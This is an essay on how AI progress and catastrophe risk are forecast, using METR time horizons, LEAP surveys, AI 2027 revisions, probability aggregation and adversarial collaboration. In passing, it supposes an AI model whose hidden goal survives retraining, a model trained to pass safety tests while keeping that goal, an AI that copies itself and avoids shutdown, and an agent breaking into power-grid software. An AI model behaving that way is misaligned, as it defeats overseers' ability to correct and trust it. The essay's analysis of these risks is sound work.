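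Short-range forecasts can also be badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. A single unusually fast period could explain why so many groups underestimated progress at once, so the result doesn't show that they will do so next time.

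Some people shorten the period but keep the sweeping outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarises a November prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". By late 2027 everyone will know whether a takeover has happened, but because of the word "potential", a year without one wouldn't clearly refute the prediction.

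### A milestone people can measure

The best-known milestone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then estimates how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

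In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts forecast how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase the median expert expected over eight months.

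By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of them. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone scoring LEAP's year-end forecast now has to choose between the old tasks, which barely separate the best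 models, and new tasks the forecasters had never seen.

Even before May, the error bars were very wide. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous record was about five hours, so the interval ranged from almost no progress to nearly three times Cotra's year-end figure.

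The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the same proportional increase in the horizon doesn't always require the same improvement in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

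### How much of an AGI date is definition

AGI is a more ambitious milestone, and people disagree widely about when it will arrive. Under LEAP's definition, a commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. LEAP's question is whether more than half of its panellists will agree that such a system exists.

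The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the overall chances are lower. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until some years later. Likewise, the experts' 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%.

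In November 2026 Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. That standard is much easier to meet than outperforming nine in ten professionals in every office job, and it includes no price limit or vote.

The choice of milestone alone can move a forecast by decades, even when the forecasters are the same. The median LEAP expert expects AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the same panel's median date for AGI.

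Forecasters also differ when the milestone is roughly the same. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, predicts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is a more demanding milestone than LEAP's. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. LEAP's experts gave their own milestone only a 20% chance by 2039, so the definition can't explain the whole difference. Much of it must come from different beliefs about the speed of progress, and some from six months of extra evidence. Working out exactly how much each contributes would require Legg's answer to LEAP's question.

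A predicted date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Even with a test, people can disagree, because the score can depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments with the standard setup, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and has proposed a harder test, which is whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, calls this the Einstein Test.

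### When frequent revision is a good sign

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, its main forecasters had moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

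In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In April they moved their dates earlier again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3), roughly a third of his total shift.

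In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely moved their dates but changed their method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the speed-up multiplier minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The multiplier minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take 21 months and end in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give late 2027.

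Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers, unless people deliberately slow development.

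Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A consistent forecaster may reverse direction, because if she could predict which way her next revision would go, she would make it now. But she can revise too much. Suppose her probability for an event goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 75% and then 35%. If *p* is her starting probability, her squared changes should on average add up to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here. Hers add up to 0.53. One such sequence could be bad luck, but if her forecasts usually look like this, she is overreacting to the news.

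To its credit, the AI Futures Project explains its revisions and grades its own scenario. The 4% is more worrying, because when something that improbable happens within three months, the model was probably wrong, and the project reached no strong conclusion about why. Much of each forecast also comes from outside the model. In an AI Futures Project discussion, one forecaster guesses that the biggest remaining difference between the two main forecasters is "a pure vibes-level difference". In August, Kokotajlo gained some confidence because three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three.

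The AI Futures Project says another year of data should, on average, narrow the uncertainty in a forecast. But it says the uncertainty could grow if progress turned out to be slow, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

Slow revision doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the subject either. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. They may have been judging calmly or paying little attention. People who expect AI to transform the world "eventually" never have to revise their forecast, because no result can contradict it.

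### Conditions and conditional trees

Popper accepted conditional predictions. A forecaster who makes one doesn't have to guess what governments will decide, but she does have to state the condition. Until August, the AI Futures Project's notes implied that its dates allowed for political slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. The dates are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. If governments do slow it down, nobody will be able to test those dates, and anyone who wants to know when the technology will arrive also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

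Conditions can also help forecasters decide what to watch. To build a conditional tree, forecasters start with a long-range question and look for earlier questions whose answers would change their estimate most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2070. She considers asking whether, by 2030, outside testers will find that a leading company's model still pursues a hidden goal after two attempts to train it out. She thinks they would find this in 60% of the futures in which people later lose control, and in 20% of the others.

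The chance of a "yes" is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would raise her estimate to 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.04 / 0.76 = 5.3%. She can compare this question with others by the expected squared change in her estimate, which is also how much she expects the answer to improve her Brier score on the long-range question.

| Question about the years to 2030 | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | Average squared change |
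|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a particular coding test? | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.0002 |
| Will a hidden goal survive two attempts to remove it? | 24% | 25% | 5.3% | 0.0071 |
| Will an AI acting against instructions kill a million people? | 0.5% | 60% | 9.7% | 0.0013 |

The coding test is easy to score but of little use to her, because she already expects a "yes" and that answer would hardly change her estimate. A million deaths would change it dramatically, but she will almost certainly learn only that this didn't happen. The question about hidden goals is the most useful because both answers are reasonably likely and would lead to quite different estimates.

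To grow the tree, she picks another question for each answer. Suppose that after a "yes" she thinks governments are equally likely to require outside testing or not, and that the risk is 15% if they do and 35% if they don't. The branch with a stubborn hidden goal and no required testing has only a 12% chance (0.24 × 0.5), but it contains 4.2 of her 10 percentage points of risk (0.12 × 0.35), so she now knows to look out for that combination.

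She can't use the tree to check whether the 60% and 20% are right. Both figures depend on the assumption that the 2030 test results are informative about far more capable systems decades later. If companies learn to train models to pass the test without removing the goals, a "no" will no longer be reassuring.

### One causal pathway

Another forecaster might consider only one route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) argue in their failure-mode analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that every step of such a route needs its own evidence. Something has to start the harm, the harm has to spread, the barriers against it have to fail, and the damage has to be permanent. They deliberately give no probability of extinction.

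An AI agent might break into the software that controls power stations. Tests and incident reports can show whether agents break into systems without permission. Past blackouts provide some evidence of how far a power failure would spread, and emergency drills can show whether engineers could restore power by hand. Together, this evidence could justify a confident forecast of a serious blackout. But even a worldwide blackout would not by itself kill everyone. People live in very different places and conditions, and a forecaster who predicts extinction would have to explain why none of them could survive or rebuild.

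Permanence also means different things for different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require a disaster. Evidence that companies are delegating more decisions to AI supports the claim that a process leading to disempowerment may have begun, but it doesn't show that people couldn't take those decisions back.

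Abundance also depends on several steps. Goods must become cheap, people must share in the gains, and that sharing must last. Falling prices would be weak evidence that people could keep their share once nobody needed their work.

A forecast that follows only one pathway leaves out the risk from the others. If engineers made power stations completely secure, the risk from this pathway would disappear, but the total risk might hardly change.

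### From the narrow claim back to humanity

A critic can object that the claims forecasters can justify are the ones that matter least. For example, people did not start worrying about superintelligence because AI might complete a three-hour software task. To get from a narrow claim like that to a conclusion about humanity's fate, a forecaster needs an assumption that connects the two, which is often harder to defend than the claim itself.

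| Narrow claim | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|
| AI will cause no catastrophe before 2030 | The yearly risk won't rise much afterwards |
| AGI will exist before 2100 | AGI will decide whether humanity flourishes or loses control |
| If a hidden goal survives retraining, loss of control is more likely | Later, more capable systems will fail in similar ways |
| AI agents could cause a long blackout | People could not recover, and other routes matter less |

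Two people could both accept LEAP's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. If one thinks AGI would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks 50%, their overall estimates of an AGI catastrophe are 0.8% and 40%. A better forecast of when AGI will arrive would do little to narrow that gap.

Even the step from tests to ordinary work is uncertain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A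 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 20 months if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

The critic is right that a successful narrow forecast usually does little to confirm a sweeping one, but a failed one can do much more to undermine it. Suppose a reader gives the continuity forecast a 50% chance of being right. She thinks there is a 95% chance that AI won't match top experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030 if the forecast is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If 2030 passes without such a system, her confidence in continuity should rise only to 61%, but if one arrives by then, it should fall to 11%.

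Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of doom would likewise lose much of its support if developers learned to reliably remove unintended goals from AI systems. Narrow results can test a sweeping forecast only if forecasters say beforehand which results they expect and how much the opposite would surprise them.

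## Combining methods and rival views

Nobody has tested any theory of humanity's future with AI well enough for a careful forecaster to rely on it alone. But she can combine several imperfect theories, as long as they tend to fail in different ways. For example, a trend model may miss a sudden change that a historian would expect, while the historian may miss a steady trend. A conclusion is safer when both support it.

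### Hedgehogs and foxes

In a 1953 essay, Isaiah Berlin borrowed the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Berlin used it to sort writers, partly as a game. He called Plato and Dostoevsky hedgehogs because they related everything to one central vision, and he called Shakespeare a fox.

Philip Tetlock tested whether foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and used a questionnaire to find out how they thought. The foxes' probabilities matched events better than the hedgehogs' did. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew enough to find support for their big idea almost anywhere. Whether an expert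 was an optimist or a pessimist mattered much less. Even the foxes did worse than statistical models that extended past trends.

Tetlock's result concerns averages, and recent AI forecasting doesn't match it well. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI experts, including many people who worry about AI safety, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. Many of these experts relied heavily on the idea that models trained with more computing power keep getting better. A hedgehog whose one big idea is right will beat the foxes, but outsiders can rarely tell beforehand which idea is right.

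### What each method measures

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reviews the main ways of forecasting when AGI will arrive. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text, which they then checked and revised.

Surveys measure what experts believe. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, which may explain some of the 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues also treat the gap as a sign that the wording of the questions affects the answers.

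In prediction markets and on forecasting websites, many people stake money or reputation on their forecasts. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These forecasts react quickly to news. But a website needs a precise test for AGI to score the question, and such a test is usually easier to pass than AGI in the broad sense is to achieve, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

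Markets also work poorly over long periods because they tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2060 if AGI exists by then. A trader who is certain it will but could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about 26 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would badly underestimate her confidence. A market on human extinction would be useless because nobody who bet on extinction could collect.

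Compute models estimate when companies will have enough computing power to match some reference point, often the human brain. Modelers have to state their assumptions, which lets others challenge them. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050, and similar models with newer data give about 2030.

Trend models extend quantities that people can count. For example, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A forecaster who extends this trend still needs another assumption to predict what the extra computing power will achieve. If she extends test scores instead, she has to allow for companies training their models to do well on those tests.

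Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting websites and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider this a strong signal because the methods are independent. The methods are less independent than this suggests, because experts, website users and modellers all watched the same AI models come out, and they read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. They are also cautious about treating technology companies' huge spending on AI as a separate forecast, because the companies that spend most also make many of the boldest predictions.

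Forecasts that appear to conflict are sometimes about different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the first is predicting what AI will be able to do and the second is predicting how fast the economy will change. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption is therefore compatible with early dates for AGI.

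All these methods mainly predict timing. Surveys can also ask whether people will keep control of AI, but the answers are opinions.

### How a scenario becomes a forecast

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, so that people can test their plans against it, while a forecast estimates how likely something is. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way. They cite exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Such exercises can show which assumptions a plan depends on, even if the scenario never happens.

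Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, argues that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, and considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising way to prepare for it. These exercises can help people imagine the many possible futures between utopia and ruin, which public discussion tends to skip. Avin also warns that novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, so even a good story may be a poor guide to the future. Scenario writers who want a wide readership face the same pressure.

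*AI 2027* shows how easily readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast. In one chapter Sarma and colleagues call it "a scenario exercise", and in the next they include it among "aggressive timeline forecasts". The confusion is understandable because the title contains a year, the writers also publish forecasts, and two of them later graded the scenario against events. The scenario also has two endings but only one path to the point where they diverge. Its vivid detail probably adds to the confusion.

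Planners can reduce this risk by publishing several scenarios together. If they publish three, though, readers often assume the middle one is the forecast. One solution is to start from two questions that divide experts, such as whether current methods can produce AGI and whether the economy will adopt it quickly. The combinations of answers give four scenarios, none of them in the middle. Forecasters who want probabilities should assign them to these combinations, not to the detailed stories.

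### Two ways to average

Suppose a reader wants a single number from three estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.25%, 3% and 12%. These are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the AI experts' answers in the XPT. The plain average is

(0.25% + 3% + 12%) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.1%

She could instead convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three odds multiplied together:

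(0.00251 × 0.0309 × 0.136)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0219

Odds of 0.0219 correspond to a probability of about 2.1%, less than half the plain average. One person's extreme answer also affects the results of the two rules very differently.

| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25%, 3%, 12% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.00025%, 3%, 12% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.25%, 3%, 60% | 21.1% | 4.7% |

The plain average is right if exactly one estimate is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin to choose between an urn with 2% red balls and one with 50%, then draws a ball at random, the chance of red is 26%, the plain average. The geometric mean of the odds would wrongly give 12.5%.

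The geometric mean makes more sense if people are all estimating the same quantity and their errors multiply the odds, so that an estimate is as likely to be four times too high as four times too low. A plain average would then usually be too high, because an estimate that is four times too high raises the average more than one that is four times too low reduces it.

Disagreement about extinction looks more like the urn example, since people hold rival theories about what AI will do. That favours the plain average. However, the highest estimate contributes 12 of the 15.25 percentage points in the sum, so it matters whether the theory behind it deserves a third of the weight.

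Neither rule can correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose every forecaster's estimate is off by the same amount *b*, plus a personal error with standard deviation *s* that is unrelated to anyone else's. If *n* of them average their estimates, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors particular to each forecaster, but not the errors they all share. If the shared error is 3 percentage points and personal errors are typically 4, a single forecaster is typically off by 5 points, the square root of 9 + 16. The average of a hundred forecasts is typically off by 3.03 points, and the average of a million by 3. Avin raises this problem about expert surveys, where all the estimates "could be flawed in the same way". In the XPT, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so averaging the two groups would have left most of the error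 in place. Reducing a shared error requires finding people or methods that don't share it.

### Bringing opponents together

Organisers can ask people with opposing views to work on the question together instead of averaging their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes how researchers with conflicting theories can settle scientific disputes by jointly designing studies to test their predictions.

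In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All the concerned participants were experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

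Opinions hardly changed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. The organisers found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. But a commenter on their results pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

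The search for decisive questions was also disappointing. One of the best was expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by only 1.2 percentage points by 2030. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them, although theoretical arguments had not. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress went by without one. The economic effects of AI over the next few years, which the public discusses far more, would hardly have changed either group's mind.

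Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). They disagreed partly about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities and how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

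The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and about how well societies would respond to danger. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

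In the comments, one reader suggested that this last difference might come from the positions rather than the people who hold them, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people who have good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That is a fair point, but the superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions.

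The groups came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This agreement is hard to interpret because the question both extended the period and broadened the outcome. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the probability before 2100 would be about 2.3%, roughly 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They presumably expect most of the harm to come later or to be less than existential.

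### Mapping the disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied opposing views without bringing people together. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025 and since revised), they used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and classified these as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements.

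For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found conflicting conclusions in 82% of them. They then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that didn't depend on any other. On average, 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

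One pair is the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The debate about jobs matters more for forecasts of abundance and continuity. In that debate, 48% of the root disagreements were about forecasts. The main dispute was whether AI will create new jobs, as earlier machines did, or break that pattern by taking over thinking as well.

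These figures describe the guests on one podcast, and they depend on how language models filled in what speakers left unsaid. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But the method may miss the kind of difference the adversarial collaboration found, because someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments may never say so when arguing about AI. The results are still mildly encouraging, because researchers can investigate a disagreement about causes, whereas one about values usually needs negotiation.

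### AI systems as forecasters

Readers who want another opinion can now ask an AI system. In 2026, AI systems nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus comparison, a lead so small that luck could easily explain it. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

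In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, however, so the comparison required an extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems follow market prices and therefore overreact to news whenever the market does. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do some people on the other side. The forecaster de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted that AI could compete with top forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks it comes close.

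The AI contests also provide evidence about pluralism. Metaculus reviewed 11 of its analyses from October 2024 to May 2026 and found strong support for combining a few models from different families. Some developers add a model because its errors differ from the others'. But adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the ten best did.

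Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable for anyone. The near-parity between AI and human forecasters is consistent with this prediction. If AI systems become clearly better than trained humans over the next two years, part of the reasoning behind the continuity forecast will look weaker.

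None of this validates a forecast for 2100. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved between January and May. In a longer-range example from Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the systems learned from human writing and may repeat its mistakes.

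Alexander also asked the two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided that this was not the kind of question AI systems are good at forecasting, though he admitted it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. He may be right, but then he also couldn't rely on their forecasts on similar questions when he liked the answers.

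Researchers could avoid the long wait by training a model only on texts written before 1997, giving it the questions that Tetlock asked that year, and scoring its forecasts for 2022. Today's models are unsuitable because their training data includes what happened, and Metaculus cites evidence that they can't convincingly forecast as if it didn't. Accurate forecasts from the model trained on older texts would be good evidence that AI can forecast nuclear programmes and border changes 25 years ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of superintelligence.

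### The charge of refusing to judge

Critics can object that pluralism is a way to avoid taking a position. Someone who lists five methods, observes that experts disagree and recommends humility has said nothing that could turn out to be wrong. Averaging forecasts can also be a way to avoid taking a position. The two groups' final estimates in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Their simple average is about 10%, but neither group's reasoning leads to that figure. Pluralism can also give a poor theory too much weight, as averaging astronomers' and astrologers' predictions of an eclipse would.

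The objection holds for people who stop at the list. But a forecaster can't combine views responsibly without judging how much weight each deserves. Suppose she gives the concerned group's theory a 20% chance of being right and the sceptics' theory an 80% chance. Her estimate is then about 4% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.12%). If she gave the concerned group's theory only a 2% chance, her estimate would be about 0.5%. Because the estimate depends mostly on that weight, she has to defend it, and other people can challenge her reasons.

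She also has to say what would change the weight, such as the results of tests for hidden goals. If one theory keeps predicting results that its rivals get wrong, she should keep giving it more weight, even if she ends up relying on one big idea.

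## Deciding how much justification an action needs

A forecaster who weighs the rival theories may put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, while an equally careful colleague puts it at 0.5%. Whether either estimate is good enough depends on how it will be used and who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

### From private belief to law

Someone who only wants to form an opinion doesn't have to justify it to anyone. In their essay for Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to predicting the odds for the Kentucky Derby, where listeners can accept or ignore the forecast. A foundation choosing research projects needs somewhat better reasons, because it turns other applicants away, but it can sensibly fund a project that is unlikely to succeed. Because nobody knows whether the risk is 0.5% or 4%, research that might settle the question is worth funding.

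Companies can also act on forecasts that outsiders reject, as long as the action mainly restricts the company itself. Investors who think the restriction is foolish can sell their shares. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

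Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts of extinction in private decisions. But a company that continues work it thinks may endanger everyone has made a decision on behalf of people outside the company, who can't opt out of the risk, so it owes them reasons too.

Laws need the most justification because people can't opt out of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials act on a probability, they must be able to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. The need for justification is greatest when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would hurt the people and companies who benefit from such models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a lower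 standard for milder policies, such as preparing for job losses.

Their principle can't require everyone to agree. If volcanologists estimate a 10% chance of an eruption, a government may reasonably evacuate a valley even if some villagers think the danger is exaggerated. The villagers can at least ask to see the measurements and have another expert check them. Citizens often can't do the same with forecasts about AI. For example, a legislature that relied on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic would be asking citizens to trust evidence they couldn't examine.

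### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They leave out most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people use high estimates to argue for limiting freedom. They add that if people in "some strange future world" based restrictive policies on low estimates, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

Something close to that has already happened. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei recalling a 2025 attempt to block American states from regulating AI without replacing their laws with federal rules. The attempt would have restricted legislatures rather than individuals, but its supporters had to assume that people could safely do without the state laws.

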